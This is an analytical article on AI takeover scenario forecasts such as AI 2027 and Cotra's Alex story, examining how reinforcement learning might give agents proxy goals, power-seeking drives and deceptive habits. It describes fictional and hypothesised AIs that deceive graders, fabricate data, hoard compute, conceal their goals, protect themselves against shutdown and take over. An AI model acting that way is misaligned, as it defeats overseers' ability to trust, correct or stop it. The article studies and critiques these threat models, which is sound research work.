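# Scenario Forecasts of Takeover by AI Agents Trained with Reinforcement Learning

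## What takeover scenarios are and how they are written

An AI takeover scenario is a story with dates, set in the near future, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the will of the people who built and govern them. Several researchers have published such stories since 2025. Most concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, such as writing and testing a program. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the best-known story, *AI 2027*, on April 3, 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds increasingly capable models, Agent-0 to Agent-5, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. By September 2027, OpenBrain depends on a model that secretly works against it. The story then splits into a race ending, in which the company presses on and humanity dies in 2030, and a slowdown ending, in which the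 company slows down and people keep control.

Stories of this kind are scenario forecasts, which are dated, concrete accounts of one possible future that their writers offer as a serious guess about what could happen. An ordinary prediction is a single claim that can later be checked, usually with a probability ("an AI system will pass this test by the end of 2027: 40%"). A scenario combines dozens of such claims, and nobody expects all of them to come true. It can describe AI seizing power without supplying the premises that an argument for that conclusion would need. Forecasters should choose events because they are likely, or at least plausible, while a novelist may choose them because they read well.

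Scenario writers differ in how far they intend their stories as predictions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their goal is "predictive accuracy", though they also call the task impossible and describe their story as one of many possible futures. They add in a footnote that they hope it does not come to pass. When Kokotajlo introduced the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, he hoped only that it would "rhyme with reality". Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, says explicitly that his story is not a prediction. Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a podcast episode that includes a reading of Clymer's story, presents it as "fictional yet plausible".

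*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, describes scenario forecasting as building several plausible futures "rather than precise predictions". *AI 2027* fits that description badly, since it follows a single storyline up to October 2027 and then splits into only two branches. Its claim to accuracy is best read as meaning that its writers tried, at each point, to describe what they thought most likely to come next. Sarma and colleagues report the sceptics' complaint that a series of events can be unlikely as a whole even if each step is likely. (Five independent steps with an 80% chance each all happen about a third of the time.) Defenders answer that critics of a concrete story have to identify the step they reject.

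### How developers make a model, and how its goals can go wrong

All of these stories start from the way companies train AI today. A language model is an artificial neural network, an enormous set of numbers called weights that turn input text into output text. The weights come from training rather than from a programmer, and training has roughly three stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers have the network guess each next word in roughly an internet's worth of text. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the right words more likely. Early on, the network has only what Kokotajlo and colleagues call reflexes, such as following "Pleased to meet" with "you". By the end, it has stored a vast number of facts and can continue a text in the style of almost any author. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in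 2023, needed about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the fictional Agent-1 needs 4 × 10²⁷, two hundred times as many.

Developers then train the network to follow instructions, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. In one common technique, the model produces many answers with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless chatbot in its prompt, and developers then train it on those answers without the description. Afterwards it behaves as if the description were always there. Companies also write long documents setting out the goals and rules they want the model to follow. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and *AI 2027* uses "Spec" for any such text.

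The last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), matters most for the takeover stories. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A coding task might count as solved when the model's code passes its tests. The score depends on what the graders can see, so two models that reach the same result for different reasons earn the same reward. *AI 2027* uses the term "agency training" for large amounts of RL on tasks that a model must carry out by itself over many steps. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost without pause on video games, coding challenges and research problems. Later it gives a thousand copies of Agent-3 a few hundred chips and some research questions, and gives higher scores for more impressive joint results.

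An answer can impress raters without being true or useful, and training on their ratings can then cause problems. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an example from real models. Human raters gave higher marks to answers with citations, so the models learned to cite sources and made them up when none existed. The developers wanted well-supported answers, but training rewarded any answer that looked well supported. If a model comes to aim for answers that look well supported, it has a proxy goal, which is a goal that went together with high scores in training but is not what its developers wanted.

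A model with goals other than the intended ones is misaligned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risks, distinguishes this from misuse, in which a person has the bad intent and the AI may work exactly as designed. Saying that an AI has "goals" need not imply that it has feelings or awareness. Kokotajlo and colleagues invite readers who dislike such words to put "behaves as if" in front of them. A company can write a Spec and train a model to follow it, but nobody can yet tell from the weights whether the model has internalised it, so the company has to judge from the model's behaviour.

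Misalignment alone doesn't make an AI try to take over. A chatbot that invents footnotes, for example, is misaligned but not a threat. To explain why a misaligned AI would seek power, takeover scenarios rely on instrumentally convergent goals, which are goals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources, knowledge and influence, and avoiding being shut down. An AI that aims to write fast code and one that aims to cure malaria would both fail if somebody switched them off halfway. Much of the dispute over these scenarios is about whether training actually makes a model pursue such goals, not just whether they would be useful to it. In *AI 2027*, the AIs become adversarial gradually. Agent-3 is misaligned because it does what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good, but it doesn't plot against the company. Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, meaning that it understands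 that it wants something different from what OpenBrain wants and schemes to get it.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

According to the *About Us* page of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, four people wrote the content. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work on governance at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, Thomas Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean forecasts AI chip production and use. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote their text in a livelier style.

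The AI 2027 team wrote their scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again (once according to the website, "many times" according to the printable edition). Separate supplements give the background research on timelines, takeoff, compute, security and AI goals.

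AI 2027 says that its race ending was written without aiming for any particular outcome. The slowdown ending was written afterwards, from the same branching point, to show a more hopeful outcome, and it took several attempts. A footnote explains that this ending was harder to write because it had to get from a rather bad situation to a good result. The race ending therefore follows what seemed plausible at each step, while the slowdown ending is a guess at the likeliest route to a result chosen in advance. AI 2027 presents neither ending as a plan to follow, though it does favour slowing down at the fork.

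They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-played simulations of how companies and governments would act, and on comments from over 100 people. These figures come from the website and are approximate, since the AI Futures Project elsewhere mentions "more than a dozen" exercises, over 30 runs in all, and hundreds of reviewers. An exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included congressional staffers and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task. Sometimes the AI follows human intentions and sometimes it is misaligned. A few runs end in a world war.

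Each of these games begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The games can therefore show what people might do in that situation, but not whether it will arise or what goals training would give a real model.

Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends straight lines on graphs of compute, algorithmic improvements and test scores. From 2027 on, AI itself speeds up AI research in the scenario, and AI 2027 warns that this is "inherently much less predictable". During that year, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. AI 2027 presents this pace as roughly a median guess and says it could be up to about five times faster or slower, so the same progress could take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years. For October 2027, the scenario has to guess the strategy of systems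 more capable than the best humans in most domains, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain in September 2027, and the takeover comes later. Both events fall after the period for which *AI 2027* claims solid trends. If its forecasts about chips and benchmarks up to 2026 proved accurate, that would be evidence of good forecasting, but it would be little evidence about whether an AI in 2027 would scheme.

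### The other stories

*AI 2027* had a forerunner in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that Kokotajlo published in August 2021. He had meant to continue it up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but by his own account he "chickened out". Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, had published his story by February 2025, some weeks before *AI 2027*.

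| Story | Author | Date | Fictional AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2021 | None that could take over | The forecast stops in 2026, before AGI. |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* | Clymer | By February 2025 | U3 | U3 hides its goals and gains covert control of its creators' systems. It later confines the few human survivors. |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Agent-4, Agent-5, Consensus-1 | OpenBrain presses on. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the rest. |
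| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Agent-4 | OpenBrain slows down, and humans keep control. |

The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a good alternative scenario and names three earlier ones that would have qualified: Clymer's scenario, *A History of The Future*, and *AI and Leviathan*. David Abecassis, who advised on early drafts of *AI 2027*, wrote another branch of it.

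### Five steps, and three ways to handle a step

The takeover stories share a skeleton:

1. Training on tasks gives the AI goals of its own.
2. People fail to detect this, or detect it and fail to act.
3. AI speeds up AI research.
4. The AI gains the means to win.
5. The AI uses them.

The steps are numbered in logical rather than chronological order. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research is already running 50% faster in early 2026, long before any model turns against the company. The steps also affect one another. By April 2027, Agent-3 does in a day what takes people several days to check, so faster research makes detection harder. In October 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and the company's leaders must decide whether to stop. The scenario's two endings are the same up to this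 point, then differ in whether people act. Clymer's characters also worry about their AI but largely set this aside because commercial and geopolitical rivals are close.

An author can argue for a step in a scenario by giving reasons, narrate it by describing it happening without giving reasons, or assume it by relying on it without saying so. Readers can easily miss the difference because a vivid scene feels like evidence. The main text of *AI 2027* is narrative, and most of the arguments are in footnotes, supplements and fold-out boxes.

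AI 2027 combines argument, narration and assumption in its March 2027 episode. OpenBrain's models no longer reason only in written words, their chain of thought. They also pass along vectors of numbers that people cannot simply read, which the scenario calls neuralese. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this would make models more capable. One token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as a single number inside the network. A vector holds several thousand such numbers, so over 1,000 times more information can pass from one step of reasoning to the next. They mostly narrate the breakthrough itself. As far as they knew, no leading company had put the idea into its best models, probably because it makes training less efficient. They forecast that better techniques will have changed this by April 2027, but say little about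 what those techniques would be. They assume that OpenBrain would give up the readable record as soon as something stronger came along. Nobody in the story weighs that loss when the change is made, although Kokotajlo and colleagues write that misalignment would be much easier to notice if the AIs still reasoned in mostly faithful English, and that their story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

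## How AI 2027 gets from task training to a drive for power

In AI 2027, Agent-4 picks up the aims of gathering influence and avoiding shutdown from the same training tasks that make it a good programmer, without anyone at OpenBrain telling it to pursue them. The story depends on this step, because if training produced only skill, OpenBrain would have a very powerful research tool and no opponent. A fold-out box in the scenario briefly explains how it happens. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) gives the longer reasoning, including outcomes that the scenario does not depict and the odds that three of the scenario's authors assign to each.

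### The training of Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4

In AI 2027, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day with data that the previous day's version produced, and it spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves solving long tasks. By March 2027, copies of Agent-2 in three huge datacenters produce training data day and night, while two more update the weights.

Agent-3 gets much of its skill from iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, OpenBrain gives a model, M₀, far more computing power per problem than would be practical in everyday use. M₀ thinks for longer, uses tools, consults other AIs, or makes many attempts, of which only the best are kept after careful evaluation. The result is a better but slower system, Amp(M₀). In the distillation step, OpenBrain trains a new model, M₁, to reach the same results faster and with less computing power.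 It then amplifies M₁ and repeats the cycle. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at Go this way, using a search through possible moves for amplification.

The technique has worked for years on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In AI 2027, models can now judge vaguer things, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough for OpenBrain to use the technique on many other tasks. A flaw in the judging can then do harm repeatedly, because each round keeps what the judges prefer and the next model learns from it.

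Kokotajlo supposes that about 95% of OpenBrain's research effort and experimental compute goes into making the AIs better at their tasks. Programs score the tasks they can check and other AIs score the rest, with hardly any people involved. The Spec matters for a small portion of the tasks, mostly those that resemble a chat or involve a harmful request. It is often irrelevant to the coding and computer work that makes up most of the training.

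Agent-3 can work by itself for weeks, although very few of its training tasks last that long. Kokotajlo thinks this is mostly because the model is clever enough, and has practised on enough different short tasks, to generalize to long ones. If he is right, most of what Agent-3 does on a long project is behaviour that no grader has ever scored, so high marks in training are weak evidence of how it will behave in the third week.

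Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through heavier training of the same kind. Copies of Agent-4, organized into giant virtual corporations, attempt long projects that are mostly simulated but include some real AI research. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade the results and check conduct, such as whether Agent-4 says the right things about politics and moral dilemmas. A small part of the training aims at honesty, but the graders can't tell an honest statement from one that merely looks honest, except within a fairly narrow range of checkable claims. OpenBrain had the same problem with Agent-3, which sometimes made up data before its honesty training. The fabrications became rarer as that training went on, but the company could not tell whether the model had become more honest or better at lying.

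### How a helpful assistant comes to want power

In AI 2027, the pretrained model has no worrying goals. The scenario supposes that it imitates authors using circuits that take a description of an author and produce matching text. It also understands human concepts about as well as people do, from simple ones like "sandwich" to disputed ones like "virtuous". Instruction training then fixes the description as that of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant built by OpenBrain, and AI 2027 calls this fixed description the model's identity. In the scenario this stage succeeds, giving the model roughly the character that OpenBrain wanted.

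Agency training then damages the identity in two ways, which the team call distortion and subversion.

Distortion changes the meaning or relative importance of the words in the model's identity. For example, the model stops treating convenient phrasing, or statements it isn't sure are false, as dishonest. Or it concludes that it is a helpful, harmless and honest assistant rather than simply an honest one, so it may lie when a task requires it. If an experiment fails and the grader can't tell that failure from a partial success, a model that reports a partial success will score higher than one that reports the failure plainly. Training will then favour whatever reading of "honest" permits the false report.

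Kokotajlo compares this with what happens to people. An engineer who thinks the American military is unethical gets a lucrative offer from a defence contractor and comes to think the military is good. An employee of an idealistic organization learns, after some stressful disagreements, to avoid office politics and focus on the job. Neither person made a decision to give up a principle. Kokotajlo also allows that this may not happen to an AI, because the training algorithm may find no path from the current weights to higher-scoring ones.

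In subversion, a model comes to want something for its own sake that was at first only useful. AI 2027 mentions gathering information, accumulating resources, and impressing and flattering people. Accumulating resources is the clearest example, and the following version fills in the details.

Suppose Agent-3 gets a research question whose experiment needs eight chips. Early in agency training, it reasons that the researchers want an answer and that getting one requires the experiment, so it reserves eight chips. On some attempts it happens to reserve twelve. Chips fail and jobs run over, so attempts with spare chips finish more often and score higher on average. RL strengthens whatever led to the high scores, and over thousands of tasks the model acquires a habit of reserving more chips than it needs.

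At this stage, the habit of acquiring spare chips still fits the model's identity, and the model could truthfully explain that the chips help it to help. But reasoning this through takes computation every time and occasionally lowers the score, as when the model correctly works out that eight chips are enough and then one breaks. Training therefore favours attempts that skip the reasoning. Eventually the model acquires chips whenever it can, without first considering whether anyone benefits. The change would show only when getting chips conflicts with helping. For example, if the researchers on a project would be better off with the chips back, a model that wanted chips in order to help would return them, but this one would try to keep them.

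The example also shows that this works only if hoarding goes unpunished and remembering the purpose takes enough effort to matter. If OpenBrain's graders deduct points for idle chips, the habit may never form, and one of the drives the team gives Agent-4 is to budget compute effectively. For a model that already reasons at length about every task, one more thought about why it wants the chips may take almost no extra effort. Kokotajlo doesn't estimate that effort, though much depends on it.

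As agency training continues, the model's goals change less and less. Kokotajlo expects them to change more in the first tenth of training than in the rest. He also suspects that the model learns to "play the training game", an idea from a 2022 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Such a model behaves in ways the graders like while knowingly disregarding what they meant, so further training does little to change its goals.

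Agent-4's heavier training adds to the damage until the assistant is unrecognizable. Its main drives are to write code that works, find problems quickly and make the codebase faster, all of which come directly from its work. It also has drives to gain knowledge, be curious and gain power, which training rewarded unintentionally. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profit and sees regulations as a nuisance to comply with when he must.

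In a footnote, AI 2027 defines gaining power as becoming better able to accomplish a wide set of possible goals. In technical work, this might only mean securing extra chips. AI 2027 says it "may generalize" to what people ordinarily call seeking power. The scenario depends heavily on that possibility, because always asking for a bigger server is very different from planning a coup.

### Six hypotheses and three sets of odds

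Kokotajlo distinguishes six kinds of goal that training might give an AI at the level of Agent-3, and Agent-4's drives are one choice from that list.

The AI might become helpful, harmless and honest, as the Spec requires, because the company trains it on the Spec and says that this is the aim. But graders sometimes reward breaches of the Spec, such as appearing honest without being honest. Whenever following the Spec would lower the AI's score, training pushes the AI away from following it.

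The model might instead do what its developers intended, even where that conflicts with the Spec. A thousand-page Spec would still have gaps and unwanted consequences, as legal codes do, and a model this capable can infer what people meant. But that doesn't mean it will adopt their intentions. OpenBrain's hundreds of employees also have differing intentions, which affect training only indirectly, whereas the grading models use the Spec directly.

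Kokotajlo himself thinks the most likely result is that a model adopts an unintended version of the Spec or of the developers' intentions, in which some parts take hold and others don't, or take hold in a distorted form. A rule against threatening users doesn't lower a model's score, but a rule to refuse work on unethical schemes does, because the model will turn down some tasks it would have been rewarded for and spend time thinking about others. Similarly, suppose the Spec tells the model to act in the best interests of humanity, while nearly all the training consists of machine learning research for OpenBrain. A model that pauses to ask whether humanity would prefer slower progress gets less done, so training reinforces the convenient belief that whatever the company is doing is good for humanity. The objection is that a model which has already drifted from the Spec has no obvious reason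 to keep thinking in the Spec's terms.

A model might also learn to pursue reward itself. A clever model that knows it is in training will score best if it tries to score well, so training should produce models that try to. But people's brains also learn by reinforcement, and people mostly don't live for reward. The closest comparison Kokotajlo finds is drug addiction. It is also unclear what such a model would do when it isn't being scored.

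Proxy goals and instrumentally convergent goals are together fifth on the list. If Agent-3 played thousands of video games early on, it might come to like making score counters go up, and a shiny counter in its office chat program would then distract it from its work. Kokotajlo's examples of convergent goals include curiosity and a drive to accumulate resources. One objection is that the intended goals also correlate with high scores, so the model might learn those instead. Another is that convergent goals are a rather specific subset of the possible proxies.

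The last category covers all other goals. The model might learn how AIs behave from science fiction in its pretraining data. It might reason its way to its own moral philosophy, or to an objective morality if there is one, or end up with whichever goal is simplest. Most conceivable goals belong in this category, but it is hard to explain why training would produce any particular one.

Goals can also combine. In what Kokotajlo calls a weighted compromise, the AI always balances two goals, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. His example is somebody who thinks only about their career until they see a child drowning in a pond.

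Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each gave their odds that a kind of goal will feature prominently in a true account of how Agent-3 behaves:

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
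| Proxies and convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The figures in a column can add up to more than 100% because each is the probability of one kind of goal, and an AI can have several prominent goals at once. Kokotajlo's figures for the six kinds sum to 260%, and Larsen's and Lifland's each sum to 250%. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of kinds, so all three forecasters expect an AI to have about two and a half of the six on average.

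The row for proxies and convergent goals comes closest to what happens to Agent-4, but it supports the scenario less strongly than its odds of 50%, 80% and 50% make it appear. The row covers proxies such as the score counter as well as the drive for power, and a goal can feature prominently without overriding everything else. The odds on if-else compromises are evidence against the scenario. Kokotajlo describes a model that chases reward in 95% of circumstances but obeys the Spec whenever the Spec is explicit and unambiguous. A ban on killing people is about as unambiguous as a rule can be, so an AI like that would be misaligned, and might routinely cheat on its experiments, without being willing to kill people, which the race ending requires.

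### The maze experiment

Kokotajlo's best evidence for proxy goals is a small experiment. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, and during training they always put the cheese somewhere near the top right-hand corner. When they later moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. It had learned something like "go to the top right, and once you are there, go to the cheese".

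The researchers correctly rewarded the network for reaching the cheese, but in every training maze a network that sought the corner would have scored the same as one that sought cheese. The network could also have learned to fetch cheese in the corner and avoid it elsewhere. The result depended on which rule was easiest for this kind of network to learn, and Kokotajlo calls predicting that "more an art than a science (if even that)".

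Goals can therefore go wrong in two separate ways. The main text of AI 2027 blames the graders, who reward what looks honest. The maze example shows that a model can learn the wrong goal even when every grade is correct, if training never includes situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. Better graders would help only with the first problem.

The maze is weak evidence for a drive for power, however, because a corner is useless. The researchers could have prevented the habit of heading for the corner by scattering the cheese all over the maze. OpenBrain makes its training about as varied as it can, which should remove most accidental proxies of this kind. But variety does not remove habits that help with almost every task, such as gathering information and resources. That is the best reason to expect convergent goals in particular, and it makes the video-game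 counter a less worrying example than the spare chips.

The claim about grading is the best supported in this step. The team explain how the pressure arises and why OpenBrain can't remove it, and when they published they could already cite an OpenAI model that had hacked its graders. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make a similar case in an academic position paper. They argue that AI systems as able as people, if trained like today's most capable models, could learn to deceive to get higher reward, develop misaligned goals that carry over to situations outside their training, and pursue those goals by seeking power. They present each of these outcomes only as a possibility. Bad grading alone explains an AI like Agent-3, which cares too much about how its work looks. Agent-4 also wants power for its own sake, doesn't care about people, and belongs to a collective that protects itself, and each of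 these traits needs its own explanation.

### Does reward make a model want reward?

The gap between Kokotajlo's 50% for reward and Larsen's 5% matters because an AI that wants high scores may behave quite differently after training from one that wants chips and influence. The dispute is older than AI 2027. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that RL does not in general produce agents that care mainly about reward. Turner is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and the AI 2027 team cite his work.

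Turner describes reward as a number that determines how the training algorithm changes the network, which need never think about that number. For example, a person might press a button to give a robot reward each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot's thoughts at those moments are mostly about trash and bins, so the reward strengthens habits such as "if there is trash in front of me, pick it up". If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no reason to press it, because nothing in its history has strengthened a desire for button presses. A robot that cares about tidy rooms even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn the robot into something that no longer tidies.

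Turner argues that selecting models for high reward doesn't have to produce models that aim for reward, as many people assume. The same reasoning would imply that people care above all about passing on their genes, since evolution selected them for that, but few people do. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for everything that always comes with it. If the only red object in a game is the goal, training favours agents that aim for red objects as much as agents that aim for reward.

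Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments. He argued that a model that understands its situation well can follow the policy "do what I expect to be rewarded", which tends to outperform "try to complete the task". Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, should therefore select that policy over time. Christiano also found the comparison with people weak evidence, because human brains do much more than seek reward. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent might come to care about the task early on, while task and reward still coincide, and then avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Christiano thought this would work only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that they never quite do, because a model trained on human ratings can almost always do a little better by predicting which answer the rater will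 like best.

Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary RL to produce it by itself. He had pictured agents that know nothing about reward when RL begins, whereas language models have already learned about it from text, so RL could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

AI 2027 says that Agent-4 ends up with the values that make it perform best in training. Taken literally, this is the selection argument, which in Christiano's version leads to an AI that wants high scores. But the AI in the scenario is closer to Turner's, with a jumble of habits that were once rewarded. The two accounts fit together only if training is strong enough to erode Agent-4's honesty but not strong enough to make it a pure score-seeker. That is possible, because training has a limited number of steps and goals may become fixed partway through,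 as Kokotajlo supposes. But it requires training to stop within that range, and one of the three authors who gave odds thinks score-seeking is as likely as not to play a prominent part.

### Power for its own sake

To explain subversion, AI 2027 refers readers to another of Turner's posts, *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, which argues that AI agents might want power for itself as well as for its uses. People will train agents to complete tasks reliably. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money, access or computing capacity, so training will reinforce the circuits that lead agents to gain it. Turner sees a decent chance that these circuits will lead the AI to seek power for its own benefit and not just the user's. Even without a grand plan, it might keep a little extra compute or skim a little off the user's budget "just in case".

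The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that this is the familiar instrumental drive under another name. Sensible agents keep savings, buy insurance and add a few extra checks to computer programs, even though these precautions usually turn out to be unnecessary. Any agent must also stop deliberating at some point and act. A muscle contracts in response to a nerve signal without any knowledge of the reason, and we don't conclude that it has a goal separate from the body's.

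Another commenter paraphrased Turner's reply, which was that Gwern had it backwards. In this view, the desire for power belongs to the whole AI, not to circuits acting as little agents with their own wishes, and no larger plan calls for it. Gwern answered that he did not understand this. A third commenter suggested a middle position, that an AI for which gaining power has so often been the right move may seek it too much.

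That reading makes the dispute testable in principle. An AI with purely instrumental drives should give up resources when keeping them serves none of its other aims, while one with Turner's kind of drive should keep them. Turner's argument makes a surplus of chips and money plausible without supposing that the AI has any long-term goal. But a habit of keeping something in reserve doesn't explain how Agent-4 works out that OpenBrain is in its way, hides this, and spends months building a successor loyal to itself. AI 2027 has to add that planning, and does so by making Agent-4 clever enough to notice what it wants and think about how to get it.

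Researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that most goals lead to power-seeking. Turner and colleagues published an influential set of such theorems in 2021. Roughly, they show that however you assign values to outcomes, if you shuffle which outcome gets which value, the best strategy under most shuffles is to keep many options open. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Turner himself now considers the assumption behind the shuffling unrealistic. Developers reward features they can observe, such as the dots that Pac-Man eats, rather than picking goals at random, so "most possible goals" may be a poor guide to the goals that training produces. These criticisms don't refute AI 2027, which argues from what training does rather than from theorems, but they do mean that these theorems can't fill the gaps in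 its account.

### An AI that does not care about people

AI 2027 claims that Agent-4's drives include almost no concern for what humans want, much as most people give almost no thought to what insects want. It offers little support for this claim beyond the comparison, which illustrates indifference but gives no reason to expect it.

The comparison with insects is also poor because people did not learn to think from books written by insects, and insects did not spend months training people to be kind to them or grade their work. Agent-4 comes from a network that learned from human writing and then took on the identity of a harmless assistant, which in the story was genuine at first. Distortion can loosen a concept like harmlessness and subversion can add new drives, but removing concern for people altogether requires something more.

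In a public discussion, a reader asked the AI 2027 team when in training principles such as "don't kill all the humans" drop out, and why. The reader doubted that the OpenBrain Spec was the model's only source of human values, since the model had been trained on so much literature and philosophy. In the race ending, the AIs kill humanity and fill the world with bioengineered, human-like creatures who sit in offices and approve of everything. The reader asked why the AIs would kill the people they already have if they want something like people around.

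In reply, the team conceded a good deal. They said they had depicted a fairly grim outcome, in which something else can override any concern for people that survives. For example, an AI with a moral theory that only adds up consequences might kill everybody to expand into space slightly faster. One with firm rules might find a loophole, such as deciding that deaths caused by its successor don't count as killing. But the team also thought it quite plausible that Agent-4, and so Agent-5, would care enough to keep almost everyone alive, perhaps even in decent though strange and powerless lives. A footnote in AI 2027 contains a similar admission about Agent-3.

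Even if the AI kept some concern for people, the team expects the story would run much the same until its ending. Humans would still lose control and have no way to get it back. The forecast of extinction therefore depends mostly on the comparison with insects, which matters rather little to the forecast of takeover.

### A collective that protects itself

Single copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down. Shutdowns happen constantly during ordinary research, and a copy that resisted would get in the way. But the collective of hundreds of thousands of copies tries to preserve itself and extend its influence, as do medium-sized groups within it. AI 2027 explains this by comparing these groups to companies, bureaucracies and nonprofits. Survival helps an organization achieve its other goals, and organizations that don't look after themselves lose out to those that do.

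The first of these reasons applies reasonably well to Agent-4, since the collective can't continue AI research after OpenBrain switches it off. But this is ordinary instrumental reasoning, and it depends on the copies already sharing a goal that extends far enough into the future.

The argument from competition is less convincing. Companies come to look after themselves because there are many of them, they differ, and the careless ones go bankrupt. OpenBrain, by contrast, has only one Agent-4 collective. Groups of copies within it may compete for compute, and during training OpenBrain scores whole virtual corporations on how well their projects turn out, so a group that stopped functioning partway through a project would score badly. But each virtual corporation ends when its simulated project does. If frequent shutdowns keep single copies from developing a drive to survive, they would presumably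 do the same to groups.

AI 2027 mentions one other route, which doesn't involve the grading. Agent-4 runs so fast that the collective gets about a decade of experience in two months, enough time for ideas to spread among the copies, change and compete. An idea such as "we should protect ourselves" might do well in that competition. But "we should do what the humans ask", which every copy was trained to say, might also do well, and AI 2027 gives no reason why the first should beat the second.

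## How other takeover stories explain the AI's goals

AI 2027 took part of its picture of training from an earlier takeover story, Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Kokotajlo says the training setup he imagines for Agent-3 is similar to one Cotra described, and he reuses her diagram of it. Her story follows a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex, and she argues for nearly every step in the plot. Later takeover stories include one by Clymer, one by Yudkowsky and Soares, and a short scenario from 2026.

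### Cotra's Alex

Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen if a company took the most straightforward route to very powerful AI, which she calls human feedback on diverse tasks. The company, Magma, first trains its model, Alex, to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, then to imitate what a person at a computer would do. Magma then uses RL. Alex sees an image of a screen, presses keys, and gets a score for its work on maths puzzles, games, programming, factual questions and business advice. People decide the scores, though they may defer to an automatic measure such as the points in a game. Training is split into episodes and pushes Alex to collect as much reward as it can before the current episode ends.

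Cotra starts from three assumptions. The first is that Magma doesn't stop before its models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that scaling up the method produces models that can do frontier science by themselves. The third is that Magma works hard to make Alex behave well from day to day but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra finds the second plausible. She makes the other two to explore what training would do if nobody took special care, not because she believes them. Given all three, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not, though she isn't confident of that. She calls the exact story very unlikely because she expected slower progress and models that learn on the job for years.

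Alex would understand its own situation. Magma wants it to do machine learning research, so it has to know how people train models. Alex also learns something about its human evaluators from every score they give. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

Raters make some predictable mistakes. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would score better by hiding this than by revealing it. Magma's raters would make predictable mistakes too. Alex could also gain by seeming kinder or more hardworking than it is, or by improving the results raters notice while worsening those they overlook. A model that behaves well when that raises its score, and knowingly deceives its raters when that raises it more, will outscore one that is always honest. This strategy is the "training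 game" that Kokotajlo later borrowed.

Cotra then considers the usual remedies. Magma could hire more careful raters, vary the tasks, tempt Alex to lie and punish it when it does, or correct a score when somebody later discovers a deception. She expects these measures to remove most of the bad behaviour that people can see and test for. But a calculating model would adapt by looking for the errors that careful raters still make and trying to work out whether a task was a trap. Honesty could score as well as this strategy only if training contained no case in which Alex could see that deception would raise its score, and even then the scores would not favour honesty.

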